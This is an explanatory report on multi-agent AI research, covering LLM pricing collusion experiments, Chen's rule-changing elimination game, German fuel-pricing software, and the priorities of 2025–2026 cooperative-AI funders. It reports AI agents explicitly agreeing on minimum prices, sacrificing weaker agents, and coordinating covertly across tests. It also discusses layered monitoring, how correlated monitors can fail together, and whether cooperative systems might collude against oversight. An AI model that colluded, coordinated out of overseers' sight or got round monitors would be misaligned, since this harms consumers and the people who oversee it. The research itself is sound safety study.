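With typical settings, the Q-learning programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the same market for only 300 rounds. Their instructions, in ordinary language, were to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself for the next round. It wasn't told how demand worked or that its competitor was also an AI agent.

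The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated the importance of profit, and the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where the two firms' combined profits were close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first version already knew that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, since they answered correctly when asked, so the second version seems to have worked more as a reminder than as new information.

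The agents' notes suggested that they set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's written reasoning may not drive its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether it did. They returned to an early round of a completed run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

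Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms setting prices above the competitive level without being designed to. This definition doesn't require punishment, but they report that their agents tended to follow a competitor's price up or down, which is consistent with rewards and punishments. They inferred this from the prices the agents actually set and did not check every possible way of cheating.

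In these runs, both sellers used the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, set up markets of four firms using inexpensive models from four companies. When all four firms used Claude Haiku 4.5, they made 79% of the possible profit gain. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for a DeepSeek model and zero for GPT-5 nano. The GPT-5 nano firms made no gain because they raised prices so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. A profit gain of zero can therefore result from very high prices as well as from hard competition.

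Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. But Gemini firms earned less in mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek firms, which took their customers by charging a few cents less. Two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep prices from settling. A test with copies of one model would not have shown which model would profit in a mixed market or whether the market would become stable.

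In the same 2026 research as its experiments on programming disputes and hidden information, Anthropic ran a pricing game that varied what the agents could say to each other. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

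When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public price board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it is much weaker evidence than the agreement on minimum prices. Sellers in fierce competition also charge identical prices, because each has to match the cheapest, and Anthropic does not report how far above cost the matched prices were.

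### Changing one rule at a time

Adding or removing a private channel changes a deployment rule. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, turned this kind of test into a general method of changing one rule, keeping the agents, goals and task the same, and measuring the difference. The method applies the planner perspective described earlier to finding dangerous rules. Chen tested rules about who bears the loss when a group fails. In a real deployment, such rules might decide which agent loses its budget or gets shut down.

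In Chen's game, three agents have 12 units of resources divided among them and three rounds to put enough into a common fund. Each agent's goal is to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. The five rules differ in what happens if the fund is short after an earlier round. Under one rule, nothing happens. Under the others, the agent eliminated is a random one, one chosen by vote, the poorest or the richest. Chen combined all 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 thresholds for the fund to get 228 contexts. Seven groups of agents, each running on a different model, played 33,924 games in total.

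Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. They could reach 10 in the first round and all survive with 2 units left over. But under the rule that eliminates the poorest, contributing is risky. If agent 3 gives all 6 of its units and agent 2 gives 3, the fund reaches 9. If agent 1 then keeps its single unit, agent 3 has nothing left and is eliminated as the poorest. Agents 2 and 3 can avoid this risk by giving nothing. Agent 1 is then eliminated, and the other two still have 11 units, enough to fill the fund in a later round.

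Agents 2 and 3 gain no resources from sacrificing agent 1. They keep 1 unit between them, the same as if agent 1 had survived without contributing, and less than if agent 1 had contributed its unit. They do gain safety from being the poorest. Agent 1 cannot protect itself, because its single unit is far too little to fill the fund.

To measure how badly agents choose under a rule, Chen uses the *Institutional Alignment Gap*:

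IAG(ρ, c) = UR(agents) − UR(reference)

UR is the average share of agents eliminated under rule ρ in context c. The reference is a simulation in which agents choose the equilibrium that saves the most agents and, where possible, avoids sacrificing any unnecessarily. They contribute a random amount 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes. Under the rule that eliminates the poorest, the reference group loses 4% of its agents and the GPT-5.1 group loses 71%, so GPT-5.1's gap is 67 percentage points.

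The gap measures how well the agents use the opportunities a rule gives them, and a group can have a negative gap while losing many agents. GPT-5.1 does better than the reference under random elimination but still loses 40% of its agents. The actual losses are easier to interpret:

| Model | No elimination until the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
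| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Changing only the rule changed the average loss by 22 to 58 points, depending on the model. Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under that rule and only 9% when the richest agent was at risk. Putting the richest agent at risk was the most dangerous rule for four other models. Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 contexts.

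Chen then tested how much the wording of the rule mattered, using GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts. In one-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule included a sentence naming the poorest as the one to bear the loss, and 22% of the time when Chen deleted that sentence without changing how the rule worked. Deleting the sentence helped much less in three-round games, where the agents could work out the hidden rule by seeing who was eliminated. In those games, the poorest agent was eliminated 87% of the time with the sentence and 65% without it.

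Chen concludes that drawing attention to a particular agent causes the others to target it. But deleting the sentence also kept the agents from knowing whom the rule would eliminate, and without knowing that, they couldn't plan to sacrifice that agent. Targeting returned once the agents had worked out the rule, which fits this simpler explanation well. Either way, hiding a dangerous rule gives only temporary protection if agents can see its results.

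The experiment shows that these rules caused the differences in this game. It is weaker evidence about other deployments, because the game is very simple, with no communication and no form of loss except elimination. Chen recommends repeating the test with a deployment's own models and tasks instead of relying on the figures above.

Researchers have similarly tested rules in simulated markets. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which external enforcement reduced collusion between language models, but a prompt that only prohibited collusion did not.

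### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations have to report their prices and where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected stations' *margins*, the difference between the price of fuel and its cost to the station.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team looked for sudden, lasting changes in four things: how often it changed its prices, how quickly it responded to competitors, how it responded to the oil price, and how it responded to local weather. If the biggest changes in at least two of these came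 within four weeks of each other, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers estimated the effect of adoption using headquarters' support for the software, which depends less on conditions at any one station. They inferred that support from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software.

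Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on local competition:

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

Assad and colleagues found that margins didn't rise at monopoly stations, which suggests that the software raised margins at other stations by weakening competition. If it had raised them by predicting demand better, or by charging more when customers are less likely to shop around, monopoly stations should have benefited too.

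It is less clear how the software did this. Where every station had adopted it, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, but simply matching them quickly would also make them pointless. Another possibility is that competing stations bought the same software, which then coordinated their prices or used information from all of them. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. The German data doesn't show which station used which program, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

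### Where the simulations and the market disagree

In all three kinds of study, the result depended on who or what else was involved. German stations' margins rose only when their competitors also used the software. In the simulations, including Gemini made mixed markets more collusive, but Gemini earned a small share of the profits. In Chen's game, a rule that was safe for one model was dangerous for another.

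But the simulations were a poor guide to how quickly prices would rise in Germany. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that Q-learning takes roughly one million rounds to settle, while margins in the German data took a couple of years to rise. If prices change once an hour, a million rounds would take about 114 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that their programs begin to raise prices long before they settle, and that companies can train software in advance. But the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices, so the German results don't confirm that stations' software learned the way the simulated programs did.

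Training in advance would also create a new problem. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, a measure of how far prices were above the competitive level fell by 80%. This drop is the pricing version of the gap between self-play and cross-play. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after they were paired. Their profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Separately trained pricing programs would therefore probably have to relearn how to collude after release, at their owners' expense.

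The German stations also became quicker to follow a competitor's price cut but no more likely to respond to a price increase, whereas the simulated Q-learning programs responded to both by cutting their prices. In this respect, the stations' behaviour looks more like a way of discouraging price cuts than does the simulated behaviour that first raised concern.

If competing stations used the same software, that could explain why they didn't need a long period of learning to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol stations' pricing software. This would show whether margins rose mainly where competitors had the same supplier, or also where they used different programs.

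## What each framing leads funders and researchers to study

A census of petrol stations' pricing software would answer a question about an existing deployment. A researcher who wants to find out why two learning programs stop undercutting each other needs a simulated market where they can replay a round and change one price. Funders have to choose between such projects, so their calls for proposals show how the two meanings of "multi-agent AI" matter in practice. The best comparison comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that began with a $15 million commitment. It published detailed priorities for 2025 and new ones with several larger partners in 2026.

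### From cooperative traits to populations of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave top priority to capabilities relevant to cooperation (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). For example, an agent's ability to work out what a trading partner wants is a capability, while how often it uses that knowledge to offer a fair deal is a propensity. The foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* required studies of where a capability comes from to aim at general causal conclusions, such as how a feature of training produces it. Applicants could use reinforcement learning in artificial worlds if they justified why the results should hold for more advanced agents in complex settings.

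Under these priorities, multi-agent AI is mainly a research problem, in which researchers choose a trait, decide how to measure it and look for its cause. The Foundation also preferred problems with mixed motives, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives. It was much less likely to rate a project highly if all the agents shared one goal, which would have put most of the Hanabi research described earlier at a disadvantage.

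The Cooperative AI Foundation was this specific because it had kept its scope as broad as possible the year before, and a large majority of the proposals it received were not about cooperative AI as it understood the term. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), it funded three proposals in 2024, for about £660,000 in total, and spent less than half its grant budget because it received too few suitable proposals.

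The 2026 call starts from a deployment setting in which different organisations run millions of interacting agents. The funders want to know how to keep people safe in that setting. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the call on 11 June, with up to $10 million available. The other funders are the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

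| | **2025 grants** | **June 2026 joint call** |
|---|---|---|
| **Main priorities** | Capabilities and propensities relevant to cooperation | Testbeds, agent networks, infrastructure, and oversight and control |
| **Whose agents** | Low priority if all the agents share one goal | Agents run by several principals |
| **Simple games** | Acceptable with a good reason to expect the results to generalise | Out of scope without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents |
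| **AI that helps people cooperate** | Welcome, especially tools for collective decisions by very large populations | Out of scope |
| **Size of grant** | At least £10,000, with no fixed maximum; the median had been about £150,000 | Up to $300,000, or from $300,000 to $1 million |

The funders treat the lack of realistic testbeds as the first obstacle. They want environments where agents built on the most advanced models interact over long periods, with tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. Research on agent networks would then examine how a group's abilities and failures depend on its size, its members and their connections, including whether they change abruptly once the group passes a certain size. Infrastructure research would cover the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and oversight research would cover how to detect harmful group behaviour, trace it to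 its source and stop it.

The 2026 funders still want to know how training affects an agent's willingness to cooperate, but they put more emphasis than in 2025 on following that effect through to the whole population. The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports doctoral students. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 fellows, chosen from 240 applicants. One plans to study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate secretly.

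Proposals for the joint call were due on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to notify applicants in the autumn. On 26 October, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no post announcing awards. Its newest post was from 9 September, so the funders may have made decisions they had not yet published.

### What the 2026 call leaves out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* gives three general reasons for excluding a topic: other programmes already cover it, it concerns individual agents, or it falls outside the call's technical focus on whole systems.

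One exclusion covers methods for making an agent more cooperative if researchers test them only on single agents or pairs. Results from pairs may not hold in larger groups, since discussion seemed to help Li and colleagues' agents much less as the groups grew. Testing only a pair can also miss the harm that cooperation does to others. For example, two sellers that agree on a high price would appear highly cooperative in a test that left out their customers.

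The drawback is that much useful research starts with pairs. Piche and colleagues' method for training language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit would not qualify based on its two-player results alone. Larger groups are also harder to test thoroughly. Ten different agents can form 45 pairs but 968 groups of three or more, so researchers have to sample groups or find a way to predict their behaviour.

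The funders also exclude solutions that need one principal or overseer with control of every agent, because no such party exists when agents belong to different organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead, which could change any other agent's work, is one such solution. But the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners acknowledge that most groups of agents today have a single principal, so the exclusion rules out many solutions that operators could use now.

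The call excludes work on protecting one agent from malicious instructions on a web page, which counts as single-agent safety, but covers research on how such an attack spreads from agent to agent. It also excludes technical measures against inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents, which the funders consider a separate agenda, so a project to fix the unequal prices in Anthropic's office market would need other funding.

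### Incidents with only one operator

The exclusion of single-operator solutions looks odd given the events of 2026. Four weeks after the funders announced the call, OpenAI launched the tests in which its own agents organised themselves through a message board. Anderson reviewed the most prominent multi-agent incidents for the Foundation that August, and the other two also involved one operator each. The UK AI Security Institute ran the Mythos 5 agents that coordinated across tests, and a single hacking group directed the Claude agents in the GTG-1002 campaign. OpenAI's researchers publicly described their agents' coordination on 5 August, three days before proposals were due, so few applicants could have taken it into account.

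However, the exclusion applies to solutions, not incidents. A tool that detects unexpected coordination from partial records of agents' messages would be in scope, and might have found OpenAI's message board. A proposal to redesign OpenAI's test environment would probably be out of scope, because it would depend on OpenAI's control of the whole system.

The funders also ask applicants to identify a market, coordination or incentive failure that makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. As long as the harm stays inside a company that runs all the agents, there is a good argument for leaving the work to that company, because it has the authority to fix their behaviour and a strong reason to if they are ruining its own tests. In July the harm spread outside the company when the agents attacked Hugging Face. If a precaution costs a company $3 million and would prevent $10 million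 of expected damage, of which the company would bear only $2 million, society would benefit from the precaution but the company would lose money by taking it. This is the kind of incentive failure the funders ask for, even though there is only one principal.

A more practical defence of the exclusion is that outside researchers can do little about a company's internal agents without access to them. Leaving single-operator problems to AI companies makes sense if they do the research and publish enough for others to check it, but they have disclosed little about how they train agents to work together.

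### General ability in a group of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), one of the papers that inspired the call, treats the deployment setting as the place where the most powerful AI might first appear. It defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Its *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this level of ability may first arise in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

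They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and assembles the report, which none of the four could have produced alone. If a network could do the same across enough kinds of task, it would have general ability even if every member failed a test for AGI. People might supply some narrow skills too, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

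The argument for expecting this is partly economic. The most capable models are too expensive to use for every job, so businesses have reason to use cheaper, specialised agents. Common protocols make it easier for those agents to find and hire one another. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. It might go unnoticed, since most tests examine one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

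Part of the argument is out of date. The paper cites research in which most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, single agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As individual agents become more general, a group is less likely to become general before any single agent does. The argument from cost still holds, but Li and colleagues' experiments showed that combining agents does not reliably combine what they know.

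The proposed safeguards could be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong, because they would also apply to groups of less capable agents and to several AGIs interacting with one another. The safeguards are organized in four layers around a controlled market in which agents trade services.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Market design** | Make harmful group behaviour difficult or expensive | Limited links to the outside world, fees, automatic pauses, verified identities |
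| **Baseline agent safety** | Keep unreliable agents out | Alignment, resistance to attack, a dependable way to stop each agent |
| **Monitoring and oversight** | Find problems that the rules did not anticipate | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, deliberate attacks as tests |
| **Regulation** | Hold people responsible from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

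A small fee for each message or request would make an agent pay for some of the burden it puts on others. In the Anthropic experiment where agents flooded a computer system with 2.4 million job requests to get 117 accepted, a fee of a tenth of a cent per request would have totalled $2,400, or about $20 per accepted job, giving the agents a reason to send fewer requests. Tomašev and colleagues also propose charging agents for filling a shared database with repetitive material. They recognise that both kinds of fee could discourage useful activity, since repetition is sometimes desirable.

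Several imperfect layers can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of dangerous events. If their failures are independent, all four will miss about one dangerous event in 10,000. But if 1% of dangerous events can get past all four layers, the combined miss rate is about 1%, roughly a hundred times as high. This is a realistic concern when agents, monitors and AI judges may all run on the same few models.

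A bigger difficulty is that whoever controls the market's central systems could abuse them, and a powerful group of agents might take them over. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this tension between central enforcement and the risk of capture but do not resolve it. They also expect patchwork AGI to emerge spontaneously, quite possibly among agents whose owners never joined a controlled market. The safeguards would then protect people only if governments or major platforms could require agents to join.

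### Identity, reputation and commitment

The 2026 funders take a less ambitious approach to the same problem. *Agent infrastructure* is the set of shared systems outside the agents that shapes how they deal with one another, such as a register showing who owns each agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners cite Chan and colleagues (2025) on the features such infrastructure could support, including identity, reputation, accountability and commitment. Because established protocols are hard to displace, the funders want researchers to test and strengthen existing ones, such as Agent2Agent, before trying to replace them. But it may be impossible to build a much safer system on top of a poor one.

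Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in their market to have an identity that nobody can forge, linked to its legal owner. Any agents that an agent creates would be linked to the same owner. Someone could still run a thousand agents, but could not pass them off as independent parties.

Reputation is harder because agents can be copied. Suppose an agent has completed 500 honest trades and its owner makes ten copies. If each copy inherits the good record, the owner can use one to cheat while the others go on trading. If the copies don't inherit it, an honest owner has to rebuild the record whenever the agent is replaced. The funders exclude proposals that apply human reputation systems or existing blockchain identities to AI agents without dealing with problems like this.

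Another approach is to make an agent deposit a bond before it takes on an important task, and confiscate the bond if an overseer finds that the agent cheated. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating, keeps the gain if caught, and has a one in four chance of being caught. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the bond is more than $400. If the overseer wrongly condemns 1% of honest agents, a $400 bond costs an honest agent an average of $4 per task. Large bonds therefore favour wealthy owners, and the scheme depends on an accurate overseer.

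The funders are also interested in commitments that work without a third party to enforce them. A 2004 work they cite, by Moshe Tennenholtz, shows how players can make such commitments in the prisoner's dilemma if each delegates its move to a program that the other player's program can read. Each player submits this program: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." With the payoffs used earlier, two copies cooperate and get 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if both players are self-interested and play only one round.

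This solution is strict, since one extra space in a player's program would make the other player's program defect. It also needs infrastructure to assure each player that the program it read is the one that will run. Nobody can yet read a large language model's parameters well enough to be confident of what it will do, but an agent could have a short program that others can check carry out its promise.

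In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* proposed standard agent identities and model registries as part of a broader plan for governments and companies. It also recommended continuous monitoring and reporting of incidents, and using liability and insurance to encourage responsible behaviour. The joint call, by contrast, does not fund policy work without a technical element.

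### Cooperative skills that also serve deception

The ability to make binding commitments can do harm as well as good. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 points and get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that can bind itself to reject anything less than 9 leaves the other to choose between 1 point and none. If both do this, neither gets anything. Understanding what others want and believe can help an agent find a deal that suits everyone, but it also helps the agent deceive them. Skills that can be used for both good and harm are called *dual-use*.

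Critch raised a related worry in the 2020 ranking of research areas mentioned earlier. Critch judged how much each area would help prevent human extinction, and put multi-agent reinforcement learning near the bottom because it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that could endanger society. Critch saw the most promise in work on cooperation between separately trained agents in competitive settings, which might prevent destructive conflicts. But even that work could help machines cooperate with one another in ways that harm people. Critch ranked interpretability (understanding how models reach their outputs) and accountability much higher.

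The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is *differential progress*, which means advancing skills that improve social welfare in a wide range of situations faster than dangerously dual-use ones. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for it in the Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. They said researchers would need a rigorous way to define and measure cooperative intelligence to know whether they were making this kind of progress, and presented early work on developing one.

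In *Cooperative AI*, an informal introduction to the field, a member of the Foundation's staff recalls thinking that the list of cooperative skills sounded dangerous. The writer still thinks so, but argues that AI developers are producing these skills anyway, and that cooperative AI should study them and encourage their beneficial uses. This is a reasonable defence of measuring a skill that already exists, but a less convincing defence of improving the skill or making it cheaper to train.

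One reader suggested concentrating on skills that are harder to misuse, such as *surrogate goals*. An agent with a surrogate goal is made to care about something harmless, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target that instead of what its principal values. The same reader asked whether training agents alongside deceptive ones, to teach them whom to trust, might backfire. Anthropic's later trouble with training Claude to resist hostile agents suggests this worry was reasonable. Another reader worried that more cooperative AI systems might collude against safety methods that rely on one system checking another.

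Differential progress is so far more of an aim than a result, and in 2025 the Foundation was still asking researchers to find out how far it was possible. The opponent-shaping experiments suggest it will be difficult, since the same method could produce either exploitation or cooperation. The 2026 call is more cautious and excludes general improvements in cooperative ability that lack a clear safety purpose. This reduces the risk of funding dangerous skills, but applicants still have to predict how other people will use their results.

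### Whether simple games are still worth funding

The 2026 call also excludes what the funders call "toy systems", such as repeated prisoner's dilemmas and simple auctions, unless applicants have a credible method for extending the results to realistic agents. Critics have good reasons to doubt that the results will carry over. Real agents can negotiate in ordinary language, use tools and remember earlier dealings, and they rarely know how many more times they will interact. Language models may also draw on training text about the famous games.

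In a simple game, researchers know the payoffs and can change one thing at a time, so they can show that a result follows from the players' incentives and not from an odd prompt or a software fault. They can also prove theorems that cover more cases than anyone could test. The funders cite one such result, by Tennenholtz, and also cite Agrawal and colleagues' work on the off-switch game as an example of research on groups that resist shutdown. But a new proposal that offered only a similar theorem would have trouble meeting the funders' conditions.

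The funders mention the limitations of simple games but don't estimate how often the results fail to carry over. The pricing research offers one partial comparison. The simulated market was useful to a regulator as a warning that pricing software could raise prices, but not as a forecast of how quickly or by what means.

Realistic testbeds have a similar problem. Adding tools, memory and dozens of agents makes a simulation more like a real deployment, but also more expensive to repeat and harder to explain. The funders suggest using smaller models as cheap substitutes for the most advanced ones, which would bring back some of the doubt about whether the results apply. They ask researchers to work out when people should trust conclusions from a testbed.

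A sensible compromise is to use simple games to identify a possible cause and larger testbeds to check whether it still matters. The 2026 call allows this, but funds work on simple games only if the applicant already has a plan for the larger testbeds. That may be reasonable for one $10 million call, especially as the Foundation has previously funded game theory, including $500,000 for the research group FOCAL (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026). It would be more worrying if every funder set the same condition. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security also favors practical systems over purely theoretical work, so theorists may increasingly have to seek funding from universities and general science funders.
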